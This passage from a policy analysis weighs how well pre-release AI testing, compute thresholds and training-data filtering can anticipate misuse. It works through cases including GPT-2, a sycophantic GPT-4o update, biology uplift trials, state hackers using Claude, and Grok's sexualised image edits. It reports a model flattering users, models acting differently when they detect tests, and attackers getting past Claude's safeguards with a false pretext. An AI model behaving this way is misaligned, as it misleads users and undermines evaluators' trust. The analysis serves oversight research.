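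A small change in wording can get around a model's safety training. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which users did this by putting a harmful request in the past tense. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the available frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature.

A developer with existing customers can make its tests more realistic. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply and had the new model write another. A developer can learn a good deal about the deployment context this way before release, which counts against the stronger reading of step 2. But the method works only if future conversations resemble past ones. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is also unlikely to appear in a sample of a million.

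Tools make this kind of test harder. An agent may read files, send messages and change records, and the results of one action affect the next. Testers can rarely recreate these conditions exactly. If they let the unreleased model act on live systems, the test could cause the harm it was meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another AI model imitate the tools' responses, and the imitations looked realistic for programming work inside OpenAI. They caution that their results do not show how well the method would work for a model with substantially new tools or abilities.

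Customers can also change a model after the tests. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Changing the software around a model, called its harness, can matter just as much. Riegler and colleagues cite results for a set of 89 programming tasks on which the same model succeeded between 20% and 80% of the time, depending on the harness.

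Finally, Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and they may behave differently when they do.

The developer of a closed model can limit some of these gaps. It decides which tools to connect and whether customers may fine-tune the model, and it can run new tests before it changes either. The developer of an open model has no such control, so a test before release would have to cover what a capable outsider could later add. Developers can also treat an inconclusive test as a reason for caution. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

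### What a regulator could conclude

From a pass, a regulator could responsibly conclude that:

- on requests like those in the test, the failure rate is probably below about 3/*n*, provided that the trials were close to independent and the graders were reliable;
- people with less skill, time and access than the testers would probably struggle to obtain the dangerous behaviour from the same system;
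- the developer should test again if it adds tools, allows fine-tuning or raises the computing budget.

A pass does not show that the model lacks the ability, or that a rare and catastrophic failure will never happen.

From a fail, once someone has checked the result, a regulator could conclude that:

- the tested system can do the dangerous thing, or sometimes does it unasked, whoever its future users turn out to be;
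- the developer's security and safeguards should be strong enough for at least that level of ability;
- testers should find out how much of the result came from the model and how much from its harness before anyone decides what to restrict;
- estimating the harm will take further evidence, such as an uplift trial or a comparison with tools that are already available.

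## Predictions before release compared with what happened

If the strong reading of step 2 were right, and a developer knew nothing useful about a model's later use, judgements made before release would be little better than guesses. Five well-known cases allow a rough check, because in each someone made, or could have made, a judgement before release, and there is at least some evidence of what followed. A warning can be right about the kind of harm but wrong about its extent or timing.

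### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but withheld the full version. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and phishing messages. It released a much smaller version immediately and larger ones in May and August, and looked for signs of misuse between releases.

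The main evidence for the warning was the text GPT-2 produced. The model could continue an invented news story for several paragraphs, but nobody had measured whether it would help a propagandist more than a hired writer would. Later that year, researchers at Cornell University found that readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of about 6.9 out of 10, compared with about 6.1 for a version with a quarter of the parameters. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could fine-tune the model to produce propaganda.

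OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019 and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. One likely reason is that the model's text often became incoherent, and anyone who wanted a fake article could easily write one themselves. Delaying the release probably prevented little misuse, since two Brown University graduates had published their own replica in August. OpenAI may also have missed some misuse, because the weights were open and it could not see what most users did with them.

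OpenAI's warning now looks correct but early. Bengio and colleagues describe the use of AI-generated content for scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, although there is little systematic data on how common or severe it is. OpenAI had correctly inferred several kinds of misuse from what the model could do, without knowing who its users would be. But it was wrong about how capable a model had to be before fraudsters would find it worth using.

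### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made the opposite mistake with GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it rolled out an update that made the model markedly more sycophantic, meaning that its replies were geared towards pleasing users even when this was bad for them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to VentureBeat (2025), users widely reported that it supported delusions and destructive ideas.

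Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and safety tests aimed mostly at malicious users. Experienced staff spent time talking to the model, and a small number of customers tried it in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given different versions. The automated tests generally looked good and the customers seemed to like the new version. Some of the expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it in its launch process. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the favourable test results, despite the testers' unease.

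Its early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial but did harm in combination. One was a new reward in reinforcement learning based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This reward favoured answers that agreed with the user, because people sometimes prefer them. It also weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test had a similar flaw, because it also measured whether people liked the answers.

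By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI saw that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It could make these changes because it had not released the weights. It has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgement.

The case gives step 2 some support. OpenAI admitted that it had not fully recognised how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it had seen much less of a year earlier. The number of users also mattered. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts it at 500 million a week, all of whom met the same default personality. But the fault was a propensity of the model, and it appeared in everyday conversations with ordinary users. OpenAI already had researchers studying related problems, such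 as emotional reliance. Testing for excessive agreement would not have required knowing who any particular user was, so OpenAI could probably have found the fault if it had looked for it.

### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

By early 2025, models outscored specialists on written biology tests. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading experts scored an average of 22% on portions of it, novices using language models scored 28%, and recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. Several companies added biological safeguards to their 2025 models partly because of scores like these.

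*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this ability would help people do laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers.

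Three core tasks represented the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive through several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

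Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. There were some signs that models helped with parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

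The researchers had planned the trial for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. With so few successes, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The trial is therefore strong evidence against a very large effect but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

Others had also expected more. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, collected predictions from 77 people before the results were known.

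| Forecasters | Internet alone | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The figures for each group are medians. The virologists knew the most about the work, but their predictions were furthest from the result, although there were only 17 of them. Much of their error came from greatly overestimating what novices could do with a search engine, rather than from misjudging the models.

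Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why the written tests misled people. Experts write the questions in technical language. An expert can also recognise a poor answer and ask again, but a novice may not. Two in five people in the model group never uploaded a picture of their work to the model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. For the DNA task, models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials.

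The last of these reasons affects how long the result will hold. Better models would help novices if they failed because the advice was wrong, but might not help much if they failed mainly because they lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports how SecureBio and the research organisation RAND reanalysed the participants' conversations. They found that models frequently gave incorrect advice, so tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. In the main example, a model from mid-2025 recommends the wrong DNA fragments and assembly method, and a 2026 model recommends the right ones. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, also warn against relying on inexperience for security, because they think the simplest kinds of misuse require only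 basic laboratory skills.

Some government findings are less reassuring than the trial. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus with models as with the internet alone, and internal studies found that novices using models could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. The five-fold figure is for writing a plan, whereas Hong and colleagues counted finished laboratory work, so both results could be correct.

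Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models, and the newer evidence is more indirect. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in OpenAI's safety documentation in which the model tries to carry out laboratory work on harmless organisms by itself, but only in simulation. After learning the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected 7% of novices with access to models to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, rising to 11% by 2030. The researchers note that models' scores on written tests have tended to rise faster than forecasters expected.

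A laboratory trial measures help rather than harm, and the only evidence on harm is scattered reports of misuse. Wain-Hobson's *Anthropic Park* discusses a September 2026 report in which Anthropic described five cases of biological misuse of its models. In one, a researcher planned to alter a bird flu virus in ways associated with airborne spread between mammals. Anthropic judged that Claude's help had been mainly clerical, such as data analysis and study design. So the kind of misuse that companies feared has at least been attempted, but there is no good evidence that a model made the decisive difference.

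### Cyberattacks by outside users

The warnings and the outcomes are clearer for cyberattacks. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete unaided, measured by how long an expert would take, was doubling roughly every eight months. The UK government said in its summary that models completed about half of apprentice-level tasks in 2025, up from under 9% in 2023, and that a model had completed an expert-level task for the first time.

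In May 2026, AISI reported that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends and that task length was doubling every few months. One of these models, Mythos Preview, completed the simulated 32-step attack on a company network. A regulator relying on the December figures would have expected the right kind of danger but prepared for it late.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a small number of them. The attackers split most of the work into small tasks for Claude and told it that they were a security company testing its clients' defences. Claude sometimes invented results, which slowed the attackers down. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues cited analyses from several companies reporting that criminals and state-associated groups used AI in their operations.

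These attacks fit the prediction that models able to hack would attract hackers, which could be made without knowing who the hackers would be. But they are weak evidence about the 2026 models, because the best-documented attack came before them. It is also hard to tell how much damage the models added, since a state's hackers would have attacked somebody anyway, though perhaps fewer targets or more slowly. The break-ins by developers' own agents show that these abilities work on real networks, but not how often outside users will get past a company's safeguards.

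The attackers' false story that they were testing a client's defences is good evidence for step 1, since a real security company might have asked for the same work. A test before release could show that Claude was able to do the work, but not whether the customer was an attacker or a security company. Anthropic identified the attackers by watching their accounts.

### Grok's edited photographs

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which then also owned the social network X. From late December 2025, many X users asked Grok to alter photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or very little else. Grok posted the results publicly, often beneath the woman's own post. Some of the pictures were of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including around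 23,000 that appeared to show children.

American consumer groups had warned of something like this the previous August, when they asked regulators to investigate a "spicy" setting in xAI's image and video tool. Narayanan and Kapoor's work shows that the general danger of intimate images made without consent goes back further.

The ability to edit clothing in a photograph was not unusual by the end of 2025, but the product built around Grok was. Anyone could use the tool on a stranger's picture without leaving X, the refusals were weak, and the result appeared immediately to an audience that often included the victim. The company's response did not require a new model. It first limited the feature on X to paying subscribers, then said in mid-January that it would stop Grok there from editing real people into revealing clothes.

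This is a strong case for step 1 and a weak one for step 2. The harm depended heavily on the deployment context, but xAI had designed most of that context. It knew before launch where the button would be, whose photographs people could use it on and who would see the results. A test of the model alone might have missed how bad the harm would be, but a review of the whole product should have caught it, because reviewers could have started by asking what a hostile user would do with a stranger's photograph.

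### How the cases compare

| Case | Predicted before release? | Occurred? | Main reason for any mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Yes, by OpenAI | Little sign of it at the time | The model was too weak to be worth misusing, and few people could observe its users |
| GPT-4o update (April 2025) | No, apart from some testers' unease | Yes | OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and gave more weight to user ratings |
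| Biology (mid-2025 models) | Yes, by many experts and as a precaution by companies | No significant help with the core tasks in the trial; no confirmed attack | Written tests left out novices' difficulties, and models gave wrong advice |
| Cyberattacks (2025–26) | Yes, by AISI and others | Yes, though nobody has measured the added damage | Abilities grew faster than the earlier trend |
| Grok images (2025–26) | Yes, in general terms by outsiders | Yes | The company launched the product without adequate safeguards |

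Somebody foresaw the kind of harm in four of the five cases, and in the fifth a suitable test would probably have found it. This counts against the strong reading of step 2. Predictions of amount and timing were much worse. They were too high for GPT-2 and for novices in the laboratory, and too low for hacking. A rule that only required developers to test for a named danger and prepare for it could use predictions this rough, but a rule that banned a release because of expected damage would need better ones.

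Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, offer an explanation for why amounts are hard to predict. They use the term "user entropy" for the many ways people phrase requests, interpret answers and adapt a tool to their own purposes, and argue that most tests treat this variety as noise. They compare current testing to a clinical drug trial and want to add something closer to epidemiology, which would follow what happens as the drug spreads through a population. Their account fits the novices who couldn't recognise a bad answer and the customers who liked being flattered. It fits Grok less well, because its misuse was easy to imagine.

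### Why the record is hard to read

Five cases are too few to give a success rate, and they are a biased selection. People remember GPT-2 because the warning was dramatic, and the GPT-4o update because it failed in public. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. An update that passes its tests and then causes no trouble is also a correct prediction, but it rarely gets written about. A fair score would need to include every release and a record of what the developer expected each time.

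Warnings are even harder to score when people act on them. Suppose developers issue warnings about ten models, six of which would do serious harm without extra safeguards. They add safeguards to all ten, which prevents the harm in five of the six. An observer would see ten warnings and one disaster, and might conclude that nine of the warnings were false alarms, when only four were. The biological safeguards of 2025 raise this problem. If no attack follows, the safeguards may have worked, or the models may never have been much help to an attacker.

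Hong and colleagues' trial partly avoids this problem. They switched the safety classifiers off and gave people harmless tasks, so the trial measured what the models could contribute without that protection. Researchers could test other warnings in a similar way, though novices working with a harmless virus are still quite different from a determined group working with a dangerous one.

When a company holds back a model, predictions about how it would behave after release can't be checked. OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, so nobody will learn how it would have behaved with millions of customers. The released models are those whose developers were least worried, or most willing to take a risk, so their record may not apply to the models held back.

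Forecasts of very rare harms are also hard to check against what happened. Parry and colleagues' forecasters gave a median probability of 0.3% to a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Those who took a second survey after seeing the trial lowered this to 0.2%. If 2028 passes without such an outbreak, that will not refute either figure. It would hardly even help to choose between forecasts of 0.3% and 0.03%, since they imply a 99.7% and a 99.97% chance of no such outbreak.

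Researchers can check the smaller claims behind such a forecast, such as how many novices will succeed with a model's help. METR (2026), a post by one of the researchers who ran the biology trial, recommends writing down predictions in advance and repeating such trials perhaps twice a year to check whether the quicker tests are still reliable. A trial cannot be run before every release. The biology trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up, and four leading models came out while it was running.

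The plan assumes that a developer can partly reverse a release. If a later trial shows that a closed model helps novices more than expected, the developer can tighten the filters, and a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable. The developer cannot do this for a model with open weights. METR also wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good filters take months to develop.

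## Choosing training data to make later misuse harder

Compute thresholds and pre-release tests help a regulator sort models, for example by whether they need extra security. A rule can also change how developers build models, so that one kind of harm becomes harder whoever the user is. Step 3 of the argument, that a rule can only sort systems by what is known when it applies, leaves out this second use. Similarly, many governments require producers of industrial alcohol to add chemicals that make it undrinkable, so nobody needs to know which buyers would have drunk it.

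The nearest equivalent for AI is data filtering, in which a developer removes text on a dangerous subject before pretraining so that the model never learns it. A rule that applied only to how models are used would come too late to require this. Developers can try to remove knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning, but others can usually restore it with little further training.

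### Removing dual-use biology from a language model

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on dual-use biology, which can help both medical researchers and people who want to build a biological weapon. The researchers, from EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They used unfiltered data for one model and filtered versions for the others.

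Their filter had two stages. The first checked documents against a blocklist of 6,178 specialised terms, which a language model had picked out from about 15,000 scientific papers on dual-use biology. About 92% of the documents in the main training data contained too few of these terms to need further checks. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, could then read the rest and decide which to remove. Even when both stages were used throughout, the filter added less than 1% to the training compute.

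The researchers also tried a stricter version that skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged. In one test, the blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

To measure the effect, the researchers used multiple-choice questions on weapons-related biology, all harmless enough to publish. Models can often guess the answers to such questions. On the original test, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second version of the test, they scored each answer separately so that the model couldn't compare the choices. Random guessing scores about 25% on both versions.

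| Filter | Hazardous biology, choices shown | Hazardous biology, answers scored separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist alone throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, with the classifier added for the last phase of training | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Filtering removed roughly half of the model's advantage over guessing on the first test and nearly all of it on the second. Scores on general tests barely fell with the strict filter and rose slightly with the other. But even the unfiltered model had learned little about the subject, because the researchers stopped training it once it got half of the original questions right. The questions also test recall of facts, which is a small part of what an attacker would need.

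### Later training and missing information

Filtering an open model's training data is useful only if the effect lasts after other people alter the model. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by trying to teach their filtered models the missing biology. The effect lasted for up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as that of the best safeguards added after training. It also lasted through ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, which quickly undid one of those safeguards.

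This is not much protection in absolute terms. The 300 million tokens are less than a thousandth of the models' original training data, and O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone able to do some fine-tuning could probably do more. They think good data may be harder to obtain than computing power. The set of papers and questions they used cost its creators more than $200,000, and a truly dangerous collection might require rarer expertise.

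The filter failed when the missing information was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for a non-expert but easy for anyone who had read the summary of a particular paper. The filtered models did well when given the summary. A model with web access might find such a summary, so the protection depends partly on what the model can access. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search engine can find the information, a person could have found it without the model, which limits the added risk.

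Circuit breaking, further training that disrupts a finished model's processing of a chosen subject, made it harder for models to use a summary they had been given. It worked well combined with filtering, but no combination withstood every attack. Adding false biology to the training data did not clearly help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions.

### Results from other developers

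Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment. The researchers used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data, then trained models from scratch. The score on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a loss of a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Tests of harmless abilities showed no significant drop, though stricter filtering began to damage performance in ordinary chemistry and biology.

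In their experiments, the classifier that did best on artificial test documents did worse on real training data. When they added it as a second check, the model's hazardous score rose slightly. A rule that required developers to use an accurate classifier would not have guaranteed a safer model, so it would also have to require tests of the model itself.

Outsiders know little about what companies filter from the training data of their commercial models. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of an open-weight model. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. Her team found that no developer had said precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result.

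The main follow-up studies of 2026 compared small language models of different sizes, none larger than those in *Deep Ignorance*, to see whether filtering becomes more or less effective with scale. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They filtered out medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while trying to preserve knowledge of related subjects such as biology.

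Rathi and Radford compared removing whole documents from training data with removing only the medical words and phrases inside them. When they removed words and phrases, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing whole documents was equivalent to dividing compute by only about 30. Both methods became more effective as the models grew. Removing words and phrases also made it easier to train the model to refuse medical questions, although one might expect a model to need some knowledge of a subject to recognise it.

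Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which may learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that get past a filter. In an early precedent, GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases quoted in the English documents it was trained on.

Developers may also be able to make the missing knowledge harder to relearn. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with training that suppressed medical knowledge throughout pretraining. Restoring that knowledge to a model with a billion parameters took more than 20 times as much fine-tuning data as after filtering alone. Again, the experiment used a small model and a harmless subject.

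### Biological models trained without viruses

Developers of specialised biological models already exclude some data for safety. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Evo 2, a genome model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Both models perform poorly on tests related to the excluded viruses, but ESM3-open lost little ability with other proteins.

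Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied such exclusions more systematically. They trained protein models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data, and tested how well each predicted the effects of mutations. Larger models predicted better, but on viral proteins the filtered models gained only 36% as much from the increase in size as the unfiltered ones, compared with 99% on other proteins. The effect of the exclusion was therefore largely confined to viral proteins, and it grew with model size. Much of the loss came from a single family of viruses, and some other families showed hardly any.

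With modest resources, the researchers restored nearly all of the performance that excluding the data had removed, although larger models took more effort. They conclude that filtering can suppress a capability but is not a robust safeguard by itself, and that controlling access to the models or the relevant data may also be necessary. Their tests measured ability with viral proteins, and nobody yet knows how to convert such scores into an estimate of the risk of harm.

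It is unclear whether durability improves with scale. The retraining needed to restore language-modelling performance, as a share of the original training, rose with model size in Maiwald and colleagues' models but fell in Rathi and Radford's language models.

### Graded access to the data

If the excluded data remain public, someone else can use them. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes controlling the most hazardous biological data before they reach AI developers. The scheme has five levels. The lowest covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. The middle levels cover progressively more sensitive information about viruses, and the highest covers data that link particular changes in potential pandemic viruses to greater danger. *Bioinfohazards*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution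 with one of the paper's authors, estimates that the scheme would restrict about 1% of biological data.

For the most sensitive data, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend trusted research environments. Approved scientists would send their software to a secure computer that holds the data, and only results that had been checked could leave that computer. Scientists who trained a model there on highly hazardous material could not remove its weights. Health researchers in England and the United States already use similar arrangements for patient records, though not for training large AI models.

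The scheme is meant for new data, so it would do little about data that is already public. It also assumes that a model needs data on a subject to become good at it. Maiwald and colleagues' results mostly support this, since ability with one virus family depended on data from that family. But Bloomfield and colleagues note that some models use genetic sequences alone to predict how well a virus will spread. They say they would have to revise the levels if models could generalise widely from such limited data.

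Other proposals concern the finished tools. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends matching the level of access to a tool's risk and checking who its users are and whether their purposes are legitimate.

### What a vaccine researcher loses

Filtering does not distinguish good uses from bad ones. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* contained terms such as "inactivated vaccine" and "memory B cells", which are also part of ordinary vaccine research. A vaccine researcher who uses the filtered model loses the same knowledge as an attacker. A filter could still reduce harm even if step 4, the claim that a training-stage rule cannot sort beneficial from harmful systems, is true. Step 4 leaves open how much innocent users lose and whether they can get the knowledge another way.

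A rough calculation with invented figures shows how much the number of innocent users matters. Suppose that 50,000 researchers each lose $2,000 a year because their models lack some specialist knowledge, for a total cost of $100 million a year. If an attack would do $1 trillion of damage, the filter is worth this cost as long as it lowers the yearly probability of an attack by more than 0.01 percentage points. Parry and colleagues' forecasters put the probability of a human-caused outbreak on roughly that scale at 0.3% for 2028, so the filter would have to remove about a thirtieth of that risk.

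Suppose a developer tried to prevent cyberattacks by removing programming from the training data, and 30 million programmers each lost $2,000. The cost would be $60 billion, so to break even the filter would have to lower the yearly probability of a trillion-dollar attack by six percentage points.

These calculations hold only if attackers cannot download an equally capable model without the filter. If they can, the filter still burdens the researchers but gives the public almost no benefit.

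Filtering knowledge out of the training data costs legitimate users less if they can recover it, and a developer that keeps its weights closed could give them access. Rathi and Radford suggest a filtered model for the public and a full version for trusted users, which the developer could produce by teaching the filtered model what it had missed. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting the same filtered model to a restricted database when a trusted person is using it. This would take advantage of a weakness they found in filtering, which is that the model can still use whatever is in its prompt.

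Anthropic calls filtering a "blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that may avoid this limitation by confining each kind of dangerous knowledge to its own module, a removable part of the network. The developer can then switch each module on or off according to a user's needs and trustworthiness. In experiments with models of up to 5 billion parameters, one model trained this way could approximate several models with different subjects filtered out.

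Under all of these schemes, somebody still has to tell vaccine researchers from attackers. But they can check a person's employer, project and record, which provide more information than a model can get from the wording of a request, and they only need to check the few people who ask for restricted knowledge. Such exceptions are not possible with an open model.

The harm from restricting data also depends on timing. The title of a March 2026 blog post, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?*, is a fair question about any such scheme, because scientists needed to share information about the new virus as quickly as possible. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. This would work only if officials acted fast, and a model trained before the outbreak would still lack the excluded knowledge.

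### Specialist knowledge and general skills

Filtering works best for subjects that a model learns from a small, recognisable part of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge is such a subject, and that this explains why their filter worked when filters for offensive language had mixed results. A model doesn't need precise facts to be rude or to comply with a harmful request. In two earlier studies, models trained on data without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour, even after safety training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

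Programming is harder to filter because attackers and defenders need the same skills. Someone who repairs a security flaw has to understand how an attacker could exploit it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this overlap as an unsolved problem for data filtering. A developer could remove ready-made attack software from the training data, but a capable programmer might still work out much of what was missing.

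Persuasive text is even harder to filter out. It appears in advertisements, sermons, court judgments and letters between friends, and a developer couldn't find it by searching for a list of technical terms. Removing all of it would leave little to train on.

Even for biology, a regulator would have to say what data developers should remove. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the data-level proposal, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that there was no expert-backed guidance on which data pose meaningful risks, so some developers make their best guess and voluntarily exclude viral data. A rule could begin by requiring developers to disclose what they exclude and test whether the exclusion works. Regulators could use that evidence to decide which exclusions, if any, to make compulsory.

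## When a rule that sorts poorly is still worth having

Step 5 of the argument is that a rule that cannot sort beneficial from harmful systems does more harm than good. Training-stage rules can sort them to some extent, but with many errors. A compute threshold picks out capable models, most of which may be harmless, and a test can miss a real danger or raise a false alarm. Whether such a rule is worth having depends on how often each kind of error occurs and how much harm it does.

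### A screening example

In an invented example, developers want to release 1,000 models, 10 of which would do severe harm without safeguards. A compute threshold flags 50 models, including 9 of the harmful ones. The other 41 are harmless, so 82% of its flags are wrong, and it misses one harmful model.

Let H be the harm that one harmful model would do, minus any good it would do. Let B be the benefit the public loses when a rule stops one harmless model. A ban on every flagged model prevents 9H of harm and gives up 41B of benefit, so it pays if:

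9H > 41B, or H/B > 4.6

Now suppose the law lets flagged models go ahead if they pass a test, which catches 80% of harmful models and wrongly fails 10% of harmless ones. On average, the rule stops 7.2 harmful models and 4.1 harmless ones, so it pays if:

7.2H > 4.1B, or H/B > 0.57

Before counting the cost of testing, this rule is worth having even if a harmful model does only slightly more than half as much harm as a harmless one does good. If each test cost 2% of the benefit from one harmless model, testing 50 models would cost as much as that whole benefit, and the harm from a harmful model would then have to be at least 0.71 times the benefit from a harmless one.

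The table compares these rules with two that don't use the threshold, leaving out the cost of testing.

| Rule | Harmful models stopped | Harmless models stopped | Pays if H/B is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the flagged models | 7.2 | 4.1 | 0.57 |
| Ban the flagged models | 9 | 41 | 4.6 |
| Test all 1,000 models | 8 | 99 | 12.4 |
| Ban all 1,000 models | 10 | 990 | 99 |

A rule can be worth having and still be worse than another. Testing the flagged models is the best of the four options until H is 20.5 times B. Above that, banning them is better, because the ban stops 1.8 more harmful models than testing does, which outweighs the 36.9 more harmless models it also stops. Banning all 1,000 models is best only if H is more than 949 times B.

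The ratio can vary widely. SB 1047's definition of critical harm began at $500 million of damage for some cyberattacks. With that much damage, if the average harmless model was worth $50 million to the public, the ratio would be 10, and a regulator should test the flagged models. If it was worth $2 billion, the ratio would be 0.25, and none of the rules would be worth having. For a disaster costing $1 trillion, the ratio would be 500 even with models worth $2 billion each, which would justify banning the flagged models.

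The example optimistically assumes that the threshold wrongly flags only 4% of harmless models. A cruder threshold might flag 400 harmless models along with the same 9 harmful ones. A ban would then be worthwhile only above a ratio of 44, but testing the flagged models would be worthwhile above 5.6. In both cases, testing divides the required ratio by eight because the test is eight times as likely to fail a harmful model as a harmless one.

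Even a rule that doesn't sort systems at all can be worth having if it costs little. Suppose H is 20 times B, and the law requires all 1,000 developers to secure their models' weights, which prevents a quarter of the harm, or 2.5H. That equals 50B, so the rule is worth having if it costs less than 5% of B per model. Step 5 is therefore false as a general claim, though it may be true of a particular rule that is expensive and prevents little harm.

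### When harm depends on deployment

The example treats "harmful" as a fixed label, and anyone who accepts step 1 will reject that. A more realistic version gives each model a probability *q* of doing severe harm, which depends on how people deploy it. A regulator should then stop a release if *q*H > (1 − *q*)B, or equivalently if *q* > B/(H + B). If H is 20 times B, the cut-off is 1/21, or about 4.8%.

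Suppose a model has a 1% chance of doing severe harm if its developer keeps the weights closed and monitors its customers, and a 15% chance if the developer publishes the weights. A regulator should allow the closed release and stop the open one, even though the model is the same.
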